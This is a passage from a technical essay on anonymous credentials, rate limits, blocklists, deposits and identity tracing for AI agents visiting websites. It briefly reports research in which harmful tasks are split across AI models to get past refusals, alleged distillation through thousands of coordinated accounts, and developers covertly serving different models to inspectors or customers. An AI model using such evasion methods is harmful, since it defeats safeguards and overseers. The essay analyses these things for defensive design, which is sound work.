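The company never sees a balance. To prove that the first request did not take the balance below zero, the assistant writes the remainder, 6, in binary as 0110 and commits to each digit separately. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1, using the same kind of "or" proof that hides a certifier in a list. At the fifth request the remainder would be 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 100 when numbers wrap round at 101. Four binary digits can represent at most 15, so no valid proof exists.

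Misbehaviour at the shop has used up the assistant's allowance at the clinic, although the company cannot link the visits. The company can also go further and withhold the new credential, which leaves the holder with nothing to present. Schlesinger and Katz (2025), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, count this among the advantages over ARC, along with limiting each credential to one live session at a time. The one-session limit makes it pointless to share a credential among a hundred copies of an agent. It also slows down honest agents, since the assistant has to wait for the shop's reply before it can approach the clinic.

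ACT's privacy should last longer than ARC's. Each nullifier is a fresh random number that does not derive from a permanent secret, so recorded nullifiers would contain nothing a quantum computer could match. But a holder can spend zero credits and have the new credential, with the full balance, issued to someone else. The ACT draft presents this as a safe way to transfer credits. It is a weakness in a safety certificate, because a certified agent could sell its certified status to an uncertified one unless the software holding the credential prevents it.

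Schlesinger and colleagues list two simpler alternatives to ACT for MoLE, both made of one-use tokens. In one, the holder has a single token and gets a replacement with each reply. In the other, tokens come in denominations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a balance of 13 is an 8, a 4 and a 1. Neither design ties the replacement tokens to the ones the holder presented, so a holder could have them issued to someone else. ACT is the only one of the three in which an update provably applies to the balance the holder presented.

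### What a thousand requests cost

Cloudflare measured the main operations of these schemes in October 2025. Its tests included blind RSA and VOPRF tokens. VOPRF tokens take much less work to issue, but only a party with the issuer's secret key can check them. The table scales Cloudflare's figures to 1,000 requests by one holder.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Total traffic |
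|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2.7 s | 0.04 s | 0.8 MB |
| VOPRF tokens | 0.1 s | 0.06 s | 0.16 MB |
| ARC, counter visible | 0.001 s | 0.74 s | 0.3 MB |
| ACT | 0.0003 s | 1.8 s | 2.0 MB |

ARC with a hidden counter would take about 1.6 MB and more time than the table shows. The reusable credentials almost eliminate the work of issuing, but each request takes more computation and usually more bandwidth. Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking tokens takes a server less work than checking credentials. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens but not for blind RSA tokens, which take more server time than either credential.

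All of these overheads are modest. At 1.8 milliseconds per request, a server could check about 560 ACT presentations a second, almost 400 times as many as with Longfellow's original proof of a driving licence. A site therefore has more reason to choose a scheme by what it can enforce than by its overhead. Cloudflare expects agents to need features of both ARC and ACT, and sketches a combination in which an agent uses an ARC credential once at each site and receives an ACT balance in return.

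### A hundred a day at fifty sites

If 50 sites each apply a separate limit of 100 requests a day, one agent can make 5,000 requests a day. Separate limits may be what the sites want, since heavy use of the shop is no reason for the benefit office to turn the agent away. But they do little against an abuser who aims to reach as many sites as possible.

The sites can use the same mathematics to impose an overall limit of 100 requests. They leave the site's name out of the context, so that *T* is the same everywhere, and check every tag against one shared list. If that day's common point is 10, the assistant's first request produces the tag 88 at whichever site it visits. Its second produces 77, and after 100 requests it has no counters left at any site. The sites learn from the list only that some agent made a request with each tag, so they can enforce the total without being able to link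 an agent's requests.

They do have to run the list together, which raises several problems:

- The check has to happen before a site answers. If the sites merged their lists only at midnight, an agent could use the same 100 tags at all 50 sites and make 5,000 requests after all. The sites would discover the repeats later, and could then link those requests, but only after serving them.
- With a million agents at 100 requests a day, the list grows to 100 million tags, or 3.2 GB at 32 bytes each. The sites can discard it every night.
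- Because ARC uses keyed verification, the 50 sites would have to trust each other with the secret key or hire one company to do the checking.

When sites share an allowance, one site's judgement of an agent also applies at the others. Cloudflare gives the example of a request that breaks one site's robots.txt rules but would be fine elsewhere. If that site could revoke the credential, the agent would lose access everywhere. A sensible compromise is to share the count of requests and let each site decide whom to block.

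Both kinds of limit apply to a credential, so they are only as strict as the certifiers' rules about who can get another one.

### Refusing whoever made a past visit

A limit applies to every holder in the same way until the holder reaches it. To block one holder, a site needs some way to act on a past visit. With per-site pseudonyms this takes a single lookup, but the pseudonyms also let the site link the visits of holders who have done nothing wrong.

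Anonymous blocklists let a site block a holder without identifying it. Intel's EPID uses one for its signature-based revocation, and Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed another for websites in 2007, called Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC). In both, every presentation includes a random base *B* and the value *P* = *k* × *B*, where *k* is the secret in the holder's credential. To block a holder it has already admitted, a site copies *B* and *P* from that holder's presentation to its blocklist. Every later holder must prove, for each pair on the list, that its own secret would not have produced *P* from *B*.

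Suppose that an abusive agent with the secret 9 visited the clinic and used the base 4, so the list contains 4 and 36. The assistant's secret is 7:

1. It computes what it would have sent with that base, 7 × 4 = 28.
2. It subtracts the listed value, 28 − 36 = −8.
3. It multiplies by a fresh random number, say 5, to get −40, which leaves the remainder 61.
4. It sends 61 and proves in zero knowledge that it followed these steps with the secret in its credential.

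The clinic sees that the result is not zero and lets the assistant in. The abusive agent would get 36 − 36 = 0, which stays zero when multiplied by any random number. The random factor protects honest visitors because, without it, the clinic could work out 28 from −8, and the assistant would send the same value at every visit.

The drawback is that every visitor has to give a separate answer for every entry on the list. Each answer is about 96 bytes, a curve point and two numbers, and the site needs about five curve multiplications to check it. Cloudflare's measurements suggest that each multiplication takes roughly 50 microseconds, so each entry would take about a quarter of a millisecond. At that rate, 100 entries would add 25 milliseconds to a check, 10,000 would add 2.5 seconds and about 1 MB of traffic, and a million would add four minutes. Better code could be several times faster,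 but the time would still grow in proportion to the list. In SNARKBlock, a 2022 scheme by Michael Rosenberg and colleagues, the site's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The holder still has to cover the whole list, but it can reuse its work on parts that have not changed.

A site could also ask for the blocklist proof only when it issues a local credential, and afterwards check just that credential, which is much faster. A newly blocked agent would then keep its access until its local credential expired.

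A site can use its blocklist to link visits. If the clinic adds yesterday's 10:02 visitor to its list and today's visitor cannot answer, the two are probably the same agent. The clinic can do this to any visitor because it alone decides what goes on its list. Publishing the same list for all visitors does not prevent this. An agent that checks the list first and leaves without answering reveals less than one that tries and fails.

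### Penalties for something discovered later

With ACT, a verifier can penalise misbehaviour only while it is deciding what to return. If the clinic discovers nine days later that a session downloaded other patients' records, the credential from that session has already been replaced. A blocklist can still penalise the holder for that session, but only by exclusion.

Newer schemes use *callbacks* to let a site send a penalty to a session after it has ended. In zk-promises, which Maurice Shih, Michael Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2024, the credential contains a hidden record of the holder's standing and a list of open tickets. Applied to the clinic, the method would work roughly like this:

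1. The assistant has a hidden reputation score of 10. When it visits the clinic it creates a random ticket, gives it to the clinic, and proves that its score is high enough and that it has added the ticket to its own list.
2. Nine days later the clinic discovers the misuse. It posts the ticket on a public board with the penalty, say minus 5 points.
3. Before its next visit to any site in the scheme, the assistant has to go through its open tickets, apply any penalties on the board, and prove that it has done so up to a recent date.
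4. Its score is now 5. A site that requires 8 will turn it away, while a site that requires 3 will still let it in.

The clinic never learns which agent it has punished, and outsiders see only a random ticket on the board. The penalty can be any change to the record that the scheme allows, such as a temporary ban or a lower request limit.

The assistant's work grows with the number of its own open tickets, and other holders' misbehaviour adds little. This suits people who post in a forum a few times a day, but an agent that makes 200 visits a day, with tickets that stay open for 30 days, has to account for up to 6,000 tickets. Asking for a ticket only before sensitive actions, such as opening a patient's record, would reduce that number considerably.

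The holder can also escape a penalty by discarding the credential. A penalty matters to the holder only if the credential is worth keeping, because it is hard to replace, has built up a good reputation, or has money attached.

### Deposits that misuse can forfeit

In February 2026, *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, proposed attaching money to anonymous usage limits. Crapis works on AI at the Ethereum Foundation, and Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. Their main example is a service that answers prompts with a large language model. Users want to pay for each prompt without letting the service link their prompts into a profile, and the service wants a guarantee of payment.

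The user picks a secret *k*, pays a deposit *D* into a program on the blockchain and registers a hash of *k*. Each request uses the next ticket number *i*, starting from 0, and reserves the highest price a request can have, *C*max. The service returns the unused part as a signed refund. With each request, the user proves in zero knowledge that it has registered and that

(*i* + 1) × *C*max ≤ *D* + *R*

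where *R* is the sum of its refunds. Suppose the assistant buys its model's answers this way, with a deposit of $5, a maximum price of $2 and an actual price of 50 cents. Each request then earns a refund of $1.50. Over five requests, the left side of the condition is $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10, and the right side is $5, $6.50, $8, $9.50 and $11, so all five go through. Without refunds the assistant would have had to stop after two.

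To stop users from using one ticket twice, each request also includes a point on a secret line, *y* = *k* + *a* × *x*, where *k* is the user's secret, *a* is a hash of the secret and the ticket number, and *x* is a hash of the prompt. One point reveals nothing about *k*, but two points on the same line reveal it. For example, working modulo 101 with a secret of 7 and a slope of 12, a prompt that hashes to 5 gives *y* = 67. If the user sends a second prompt with the same ticket, and it hashes to 9, then *y* = 115, which is 14 modulo 101. Anyone with both points can compute the slope, (14 − 67) ÷ (9 − 5) = 12, and then the secret, 67 − 12 × 5 = 7. They can then claim the user's deposit, and link all the user's other requests by recomputing their nullifiers.

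Breaking the service's rules, for instance by asking for help with building a weapon, does not trigger this trap, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the service can destroy but never collect. The service therefore cannot profit from false accusations, and a public record of each destroyed deposit lets outsiders see how often it destroys them. The proposal does not explain how the program would know which deposit to destroy, because the service identifies the offending request by its nullifier and the design prevents anyone from matching a nullifier to a deposit. A callback could solve this problem, since the user would have to prove, before making another request, that it had accepted any penalty.

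Among readers' other objections, the most damaging to the proposal's economics is that a user could make nine requests, deliberately reuse a ticket, and claim its own deposit from another account before the service has collected its payment. One participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, who had worked on the Lightning payment network, argued that a rational anonymous user would always try this. Another suggested freezing forfeited deposits for a while so that the service could file its claim first. The freeze would remove the race, but the service would then need to show what it was owed with evidence that the program could check.

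Refunds create the opposite risk, because the service reports the actual price and a user would have to give up anonymity to dispute it. A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face proposed abolishing refunds by selling answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and estimated the waste at 20% to 40%. Another participant replied that typical requests are far less predictable than this. That participant had to reserve more than $5 for requests that cost about a cent on average, and estimated that doing without refunds would raise the price about a hundredfold.

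The same engineer pointed out that the service sees much more than the payment. The length of each answer, the delay before the first word and the traces that earlier prompts leave in the server's memory could let it group requests by user even if the payments are perfectly unlinkable. In one documented flaw, since repaired, timing alone showed almost perfectly whether two prompts began with the same eight tokens. The prompts themselves may also identify their author. A defender of the scheme replied that partial protection is still worth having, because if the service links 80% of someone's requests by content and timing, the other 20%, perhaps on quite different subjects, remain anonymous.

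The deposit is a public transaction, so observers can see which account paid into the scheme. If a first request follows minutes later, the timing suggests that the account's owner sent it. Sceptics also doubted that many people would want the system, since those who care most about privacy can run a model on their own computer. Others answered that the hardware for the best models is still far too expensive for most individuals.

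For the clinic, the size of the deposit would matter more than any of this. A $100 deposit may deter someone who wants $20 worth of free answers, but not someone who can sell patients' records for thousands. A deposit large enough to deter the thief would also exclude most people who want an assistant to book their appointments.

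## Does unlinkability prevent verifiers from detecting misuse?

Most of the measures in the last section begin after a site has noticed something wrong with a visit. An abuser who divides the work into visits that each look ordinary may never give a site a reason to act. Critics of unlinkable credentials can build an argument on this:

1. Some misuse becomes visible only when someone puts several sessions together.
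2. Putting sessions together requires knowing that they share a source.
3. Unlinkability withholds that knowledge.
4. Therefore that misuse goes undetected.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether each premise is true, and of which misuse.

### Which misuse needs several sessions

Unlinkability does not prevent a verifier from detecting acts that are harmful by themselves. If a visitor asks the clinic to open another patient's record, the clinic can detect the attempt in that session without knowing what the visitor did before. Unlinkability does limit what the clinic can do afterwards, which is why some designs put the holder's identity in escrow (the subject of the next section).

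A site can control high-volume misuse without grouping requests by sender. Mozilla argues that bots do harm by working beyond human scale, for instance when they post spam or try stolen passwords, so a site only needs assurance that each visitor stays under a limit. Hidden counters provide this assurance, but Rescorla and Barnes point out that bots can trade unused allowances. If one bot needs only the shop and another only the clinic, each can use the other's allowance to send its site twice as many requests as the site meant to allow.

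Premise 1 is true of patterns at a single verifier. A parent may open a child's record and a carer a client's, so it is normal for an agent to open two patients' records in a month, but opening forty would probably be unusual. In a simpler example from Cloudflare, a site can only judge whether to expect a particular user to connect from a new country if it knows where that user connected from before.

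Premise 1 is also true of patterns across several verifiers, where no single site has all the evidence. Suppose a thief learns a person's address from the shop and their appointment times from the clinic, then uses both to impersonate them at the benefit office. Each site receives one plausible request. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated something similar with AI models. They divided harmful tasks into steps, gave the difficult but innocent-looking steps to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and gave the rest to a weaker model that refuses less. Together the models succeeded far more often than either did alone, and the capable model's provider would have seen only the innocent-looking steps.

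### Coordinated accounts in the distillation allegations

The largest published case of misuse spread over many accounts and several companies concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could reach in ordinary use. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic notes that such a prompt may seem harmless alone, and that the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from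 hundreds of coordinated accounts.

In September, three US security agencies made wider allegations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six Chinese companies and describes campaigns spread over several American providers so that no single provider would detect them. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to correlate what they see. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations and a foreign ministry spokesperson called such accusations unfounded. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and relied mainly on its own records, although it says other companies sometimes observed the same actors.

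If the allegations are accurate, they support premise 1, but they are poor evidence that unlinkability would be to blame. None of these accounts had an anonymous credential. Anthropic could link every request to the account that made it, but this was not enough because each account did only a small part of the work. The accounts were exposed by their similarities, which Anthropic says included repetitive prompts, coordinated timing, and shared payment methods and network addresses.

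If the customers had used unlinkable credentials, Anthropic would still have received the text and arrival time of every prompt. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts stand out regardless of who sends them, so premise 2 is false for repetitive misuse. Anthropic could not have seen how many prompts each account sent or, if customers could also pay anonymously, which accounts shared payment methods. It could probably have noticed the campaign, but would have had much more trouble tracing it to particular laboratories or finding the accounts to close.

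Some warning signs will become less useful even if proofs are linkable. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies tell providers to look for accounts that work without idle periods. But personal agents also run around the clock and in parallel, as Cloudflare observes in the paper that Rijo summarises, so more honest customers will show this pattern.

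Premise 2 still holds for tasks whose parts do not resemble each other. The thief's requests for an address and for appointment times have no wording in common, and their content would give the shop and the clinic no reason to compare them.

### Evidence that the holder carries

A credential can contain a record of its holder's own past, and this lets a site enforce a rule about several sessions without learning which sessions belong together. The credit balances in the last section do this for a single number, but the record can hold more. Suppose the clinic decides that no agent may open the records of more than three patients in a month:

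1. The agent's credential contains a hidden list of the patients whose records it has opened.
2. When the agent asks for a record, it proves in zero knowledge that its list, with this patient added, contains at most three names.
3. The clinic opens the record and signs the updated list without seeing it.

An agent that has opened three patients' records can reopen any of them but cannot produce the proof needed to open a fourth patient's. The clinic can therefore enforce this one rule across sessions without knowing which earlier visits were the agent's.

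This works only if someone writes the rule in advance, but investigators often find misuse by searching old logs for a pattern that nobody had anticipated. If ten patients complained that strangers knew about their appointments, the clinic would want to find an agent that had opened all ten records. It could do this with one search if agents used ordinary accounts, but if the visits were unlinkable, it couldn't tell from its log whether one agent had made all ten.

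A hidden record also covers only the credential that contains it, so an abuser with 24,000 credentials has 24,000 separate records. A record can be used to detect a pattern across the shop and the clinic if both use the same screening company, but not a pattern that extends to the benefit office if that office uses another company.

### Counts and matches without names

Verifiers can also detect a spread-out attack by adding up their counts. Suppose 50 clinics each see about 20 failed logins a day. If the failures occur independently, each clinic's daily count typically varies by four or five. An attacker trying stolen passwords adds six failures at each clinic. A clinic that sees 26 has no reason for alarm, because chance alone produces at least that many about one day in nine. But the total across all 50 clinics is usually 1,000, give or take about 32, so the 300 extra failures are far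 more than chance would explain.

The clinics could compute the total without telling each other their own figures by using Prio, a method that splits private numbers between two servers. Real logins are less regular than in this example. A software fault or a busy Monday can raise the numbers everywhere at once, so a real system would need a wider margin. The total does not identify anyone, but the clinics would learn that an attack was probably under way and could ask every visitor for an extra check until it stopped.

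Private matching can find what two verifiers have in common while hiding the rest of their records. The usual name for it is private set intersection. Suppose two AI companies have each made numerical fingerprints of the suspicious prompts they keep receiving. Company A has 10 and 25, and company B has 25 and 60. As before, ordinary numbers stand in for curve points, keeping only remainders after division by 101:

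1. A picks the secret multiplier 3 and sends 30 and 75.
2. B picks the secret multiplier 7. It multiplies A's numbers and returns 8 and 20, in the same order. It also sends its own fingerprints multiplied by 7, which are 74 and 16.
3. A multiplies 74 and 16 by 3 and gets 20 and 48.
4. The number 20 is in both lists, so A's second fingerprint, 25, must also be one of B's.

On a real curve, A could not work back from 16 to 60, so it would learn nothing about B's other prompt. The companies match texts rather than customers, so this works even if every customer is anonymous. They could use it to carry out part of what the three agencies recommend. But fingerprints match only if they are identical, so the companies would have to base them on features that stay the same when the wording varies.

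The verifiers cannot connect the thief's visit to the shop with the visit to the clinic by matching presentations, because the two have no value in common. The holder would have to supply one, such as a tag computed from its secret and the current month, which would be the same at every site. If the sites received this tag directly, they could link each holder's visits that month. The holder could instead encrypt the tag so that only two independent servers working together could compare it with others, and prove that it had encrypted the right value. The servers would then alert the sites only when, say, three sites had reported suspicious behaviour under the same tag.

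This would catch a holder who misused one credential at several sites, but it protects the user less than a randomised BBS presentation, which stays unlinkable even if the certifier and all the verifiers pool their records. Here the user has to trust at least one of the two servers to follow the rules, and a government with power over both operators could lower the threshold from three reports to one. Neither MoLE nor Anonymous Bot Authentication includes such a mechanism.

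Naming agents would not be enough to reveal such patterns either. Sites would also have to share their logs with each other, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI were still urging AI companies to set up that kind of exchange.

### Links limited to one site or one task

Contrary to premise 3, unlinkability doesn't have to be all or nothing. A holder can be linkable within one context and unlinkable outside it. With a per-site pseudonym, the clinic can search its whole history for an agent that opened forty patients' records, or for patterns it did not foresee. The user loses unlinkability only at the clinic, which already has the patient's name for most of these visits, so the user gives up little. A user reading about treatments on a public website with a pseudonym there would give up much more.

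A site can also link a visitor's activity for only a limited time. Cloudflare's *Introducing Ephemeral IDs* describes a short-lived identifier that helps a site notice when one person creates hundreds of fake accounts from changing network addresses. Cloudflare acknowledges that the identifier may have changed by the time an investigation begins, but says that old records are still useful in aggregate. Short-lived identifiers are less useful against slow misuse. If the identifier changed every day, someone who opened one record a day for forty days would look like forty visitors.

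A tag could identify a single task across sites. An agent that books a trip might show the airline, the hotel and the bank the same tag, then use a new one for the next trip. The bank could then notice that one trip included three flights on the same morning. But if the holder decides where a task begins, an abuser can call every step a new task, so the tag has to depend on something the holder cannot multiply, such as one payment authorisation from the user's bank. Honest users also give up some privacy, because the three companies could reconstruct the trip by pooling their records in the way Flanagan fears.

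Trusted Agent Delegation, the framework from Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, lets sites choose the strength of the link according to the risk. Biometric Update describes four levels. With "nothing", the site can judge only the agent as a whole. With "session", it can act on one running copy of the agent. With "account", it can recognise a user from one session to the next. With "unique", which the framework reserves for high-risk actions, the user presents an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID. At that level, the three sites in the original example could match the user as easily as with an ordinary certificate.

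The table shows how much of each kind of misuse these methods can detect. It omits single harmful acts, which a site can detect without these methods.

| Method | High volume | Pattern at one verifier | Pattern across verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record inside the credential | Yes | If someone wrote the rule in advance | Only among sites with the same screening company |
| Aggregate statistics | The total, not the source | A rise, not the source | A rise, not the source |
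| Matching of content | Repetitive requests | Not needed | Repetitive requests |
| Matching of encrypted tags | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one credential |
| Per-site pseudonym | Yes | Yes | No |
| Task identifier | Within one task | Within one task | Within one task |

The methods do little against an abuser who has many credentials and uses each for a different, innocent-looking part of a task. Named accounts do not solve this either if the abuser can open many of them. Certifiers can defend against it more effectively by making additional credentials hard to get.

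### What Anonymous Bot Authentication gives up

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their draft does not support three controls: lists of bots to admit or refuse, auditing of a bot's behaviour, and authentication of services that work for the site itself. It also gives sites no way to build up a reputation for a particular bot, and leaves it to certifiers to assess the bots they approve. They warn that patterns such as credential stuffing, the automated testing of stolen passwords, become harder to detect. Sites can still use network addresses to detect these patterns, but the anonymous credential may add nothing.

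They say the omissions are intentional because they worry about discrimination against particular bots. In their view, any control that requires knowing the abuser's identity conflicts with anonymous authentication.

The conflict is narrower for lists of bots to refuse, because a site can use the blocklists described in the last section to block whoever made a past visit without knowing who it was. But the site cannot refuse a bot by name before that bot first visits, or admit only three chosen search engines.

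Auditing is harder to replace. A site with per-site pseudonyms could establish that one visitor ignores its robots.txt file, but could not tell the public which company runs that visitor. A certifier could set up test sites that the bots it certifies cannot distinguish from real ones, but with unlinkable presentations it would learn only a rate, for example that 3% of visits by those bots broke the rules. That would be enough to show that the certifier needs stricter conditions, but not which operators to expel. If deterrence depends on public embarrassment, as it probably does for large crawler companies, a rate shared by a thousand operators will not deter any of them much.

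### Cloudflare's hashed identifier

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID restores several of these controls for one site at a time. When a person or an agent logs in to a website behind Cloudflare, Cloudflare turns the username into an opaque string that stays the same for that username. The site can see which accounts are most active and where each one connects from, and it can block one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

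Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* states that each identifier is unique to a zone, Cloudflare's term for a domain and its settings. The shop and the clinic therefore receive different strings for the same person and can't link that person's accounts by comparing them. But both sites also have the username itself, which is often an email address, and they could match that.

Cloudflare, by contrast, processes the logins of many sites. It says that it does not log or store the username as part of this service. It has not said whether it could match two strings from different zones to one person, and the user has no technical way to prevent this because the calculation includes no secret that only the user knows. A per-site pseudonym from an anonymous credential is computed with such a secret, which keeps the screening company from making the match.

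The identifier also requires an account, so it does not help with visits made without logging in, which include most visits by crawlers and price-comparison agents. An abuser can open another account, but Cloudflare argues that repeatedly having to create credible new ones slows abusers down much more than changing network addresses does. The feature is optional and, for now, available only to certain enterprise customers.

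Banks and clinics already know their customers, so they have good reason to use the identifier. A public website that would need to add logins to get it should prefer an anonymous limit.

### Different systems for different verifiers

Unlinkability also means that a developer could give the insurer one model and a bank another. The insurer and the two rival banks each receive a fresh commitment to the developer's certified model, so they cannot tell by comparing commitments whether they were given the same one. With ordinary certificates, customers who compared the hashes of the weights would notice the difference.

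The certificate limits the damage, because each model must have passed the certifier's test. But a developer also makes claims that no test covers. For example, it might tell a regulator that it has replaced a model that leaked customers' data, and give the regulator valid proofs about the replacement, while a bank still runs the old model under an unexpired certificate. The regulator and the bank would each have sound evidence, but neither would know that the other's evidence was about a different model.

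A public log is one possible remedy. Anyone can see when an entry is added, and nobody can remove one unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte value remains. Changing any entry changes that value, and proving that one of a million entries is in the log takes only 20 hashes. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend such logs against partitioning attacks.

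For models, the certifier could log each record it signs, which contains only a commitment to the weights. The insurer and the banks could safely compare the log's final 32-byte value, since it is the same for everyone and reveals nothing about who buys from whom. The developer would prove to each customer that its fresh commitment hides the same weights as some entry in the log, without revealing which.

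This would stop the developer from using a model that the certifier never logged or from showing customers different logs, but a developer with two entries in the log could still show one customer the first and another the second.

Limiting the number of versions narrows the gap. Each log entry could include a nullifier computed from the developer's secret, the name of the standard, the month and a slot number below a fixed limit. The certifier would refuse any repeated nullifier. With a limit of one, every customer would have the same weights that month, but a developer that found a flaw early in the month could not release a corrected model until the next. A limit of two would let the developer replace a model mid-month, but it would also let a dishonest developer give one version to the regulator and a cheaper one to everybody else.

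A regulator can check for this if customers send it their commitments. In the earlier example with ordinary numbers, where *G* is 1 and *H* is 10, the developer committed to the secret 7 twice and got 37 and 87. The difference is 50, or 5 × *H*. The developer can prove it knows the multiplier 5 without revealing it. On a real curve, it could know such a multiplier only if both commitments contained the same secret, so the proof shows the two customers have the same model. The regulator learns who the customers are, which it may have good reason to know, but the customers still learn nothing about each other.

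Regulators could also buy the service anonymously, and unlinkability would then make misuse easier to detect. A developer that cannot tell an inspector from an ordinary customer cannot save its best model for inspections. If it gave a cheaper model to a tenth of its customers at random, there would be only about a 4% chance that 30 anonymous purchases would all miss it. This works only for services that anyone can buy, since a developer that negotiates a separate contract with every bank will know who each customer is.

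Systems with identical weights can still differ, because the developer can give the model different instructions for each customer. Customers often want this, and a bank's instructions may be confidential. The developer could commit separately to the instructions it claims to give everyone, such as its safety rules, and prove that each customer's instructions include them.

Some developers may have a legitimate reason to treat customers differently in secret. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies' advice on distillation includes sending customers suspected of it to a less capable model without telling them. A developer that proved every answer came from the model in the customer's commitment could not do this. It would have to stop providing proofs to suspects, which would alert them, or get the weaker model certified and commit to it from the start. The proofs would benefit an honest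 customer who was wrongly suspected and might otherwise never learn that it was paying for a better model than it received.

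## Revealing an identity under agreed conditions

A clinic that catches an agent opening a stranger's medical records can lock it out without knowing who runs it. But if the patient wants compensation, a court has to know who runs the agent before it can order them to pay. Some credential schemes therefore let a designated party, the *opener*, recover a holder's identity from a presentation, which is called *tracing*. Everyone else sees only an anonymous proof.

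### An encrypted identity in every presentation

The usual tool is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member can sign for the group. A verifier learns only that some member signed, but a party called the opener can find out which one. BBS was originally part of such a scheme. Direct Anonymous Attestation is similar but deliberately has no opener.

Each presentation contains the holder's identity in a form that only the opener can decrypt. Ordinary numbers can again stand in for curve points, keeping only remainders after division by 101. The opener picks the secret key 8 and publishes 8 × *G*, which is also 8 because *G* is 1. The assistant's secret is 7. When it joined, it registered the value 7 × 10 = 70, and the certifier wrote the user's name next to it. On a real curve, nobody could work back from 70 to 7. A visit to the clinic goes like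 this:

1. The assistant picks a fresh random number, 3, which is also the first half of the ciphertext because 3 × *G* = 3.
2. It multiplies the opener's public key by 3 to get 24, and adds its registered value to get 94.
3. It sends 3 and 94, and proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid credential and that 94 hides the value registered for the secret in that credential.
4. If a court orders a trace, the opener multiplies 3 by its key to get 24 and subtracts this from 94. The result is 70, and the certifier's register gives the name.

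At the shop, the assistant picks the random number 5 and adds 40 to its holder's value, 70. The sum is 110, which is 9 modulo 101, so it sends 5 and 9. Without the opener's key, the two sites cannot match this pair with the 3 and 94 sent to the other site. The proof in the third step stops an abuser from encrypting nonsense or another holder's value. On the curve that BBS uses, the ciphertext and the extra proof would add about 128 bytes to a presentation of roughly 300 bytes.

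The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. The opener would win the linking game every time, so unlinkability would hold only against parties without the opener's key. Unlinkability would also lose the permanence it has with plain BBS, because a quantum computer could derive the opener's secret key from its public key and identify the holder behind every presentation that a data broker had kept. A designer could avoid this by encrypting the identity with a post-quantum method, but the proof would be much heavier.

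### Protection against false accusations

*Non-frameability* means that a dishonest opener cannot produce convincing evidence that an honest holder made a presentation that the holder did not make. The definition that Mihir Bellare, Haixia Shi and Chong Zhang gave in 2005 requires this to hold even if the opener and the certifier work together.

To meet this definition, the opener has to prove that it decrypted correctly. To claim that 94 decrypts to 90, it would have to subtract 4, but its key turns the 3 in the ciphertext into 24. The opener therefore proves in zero knowledge that it computed the number it subtracted using the secret key that matches its public key, and the court can check this proof without learning the secret key.

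The certifier might instead forge a whole presentation in the innocent holder's name. It knows the registered value 90 and can sign as many credentials as it likes, but a presentation also requires proof that the presenter knows the secret 9, which the holder chose and the certifier signed without seeing. A certifier that generates its holders' secrets therefore cannot offer non-frameability. Non-frameability also does not protect a holder whose secret a thief has copied, because tracing the thief's visits leads to the holder.

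### Splitting the opener's key

Non-frameability does not stop an opener from secretly tracing people who have done nothing wrong. To make this harder, five organisations can split the opener's key so that any three can open a presentation, while two together learn nothing.

In the example, the key is 8. Someone picks the formula *f*(*x*) = 8 + 5*x* + 2*x*², in which 5 and 2 are random, and gives the five organisations the values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 15, 26, 41, 60 and 83. To open the clinic's presentation, the organisations at positions 1, 2 and 3 each multiply the first half of the ciphertext, 3, by their own share. They get 45, 78 and 22, the last because 123 leaves the remainder 22. The rule for combining these positions is

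3 × 45 − 3 × 78 + 22 = −77

which leaves the remainder 24. This is the number that a single opener would have subtracted from 94. Positions 2, 3 and 4 have a different rule, with the multipliers 6, −8 and 3, but the result is also 24. Nobody reassembles the key at any point. Two organisations learn nothing from their shares, because for every possible key there is a formula that fits both.

In practice the five would generate the shares jointly, so that nobody ever knew the whole key. This takes little computation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI*, measured 8.35 seconds for joint key generation in a credential system without a central manager, though they did not test an opener.

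Requiring three of the five organisations to agree balances the risk that some are corrupt against the risk that some are unreachable. If each had an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least three did would be under 1%. If each were unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that at least three were unreachable when a court needed a trace would be just as low. At that same rate, a trace that required all five to agree would fail 41% of the time. These figures assume that the organisations fail independently, which is doubtful if one government appoints all five.

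### Identities revealed by breaking a rule

Some schemes can reveal an identity without an opener. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed electronic coins that hide a person who spends a coin once and identify a person who spends it twice. The tickets of Crapis and Buterin follow the same principle, using the mathematics of the split key. Each use of a ticket reveals one share of the holder's secret, and two shares are enough to recover it. A curve like *f*(*x*) would require three shares and so permit two uses, but the site would need a label to tell which shares belong together, and that label would link the two uses.

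Without an opener, there is nobody to bribe or compel and no master key to steal, and a later government cannot widen the rule. But the scheme then works only for offences that can be detected mathematically, such as using a ticket twice. It cannot detect that someone opened a stranger's medical record, because a carer with permission might send exactly the same request.

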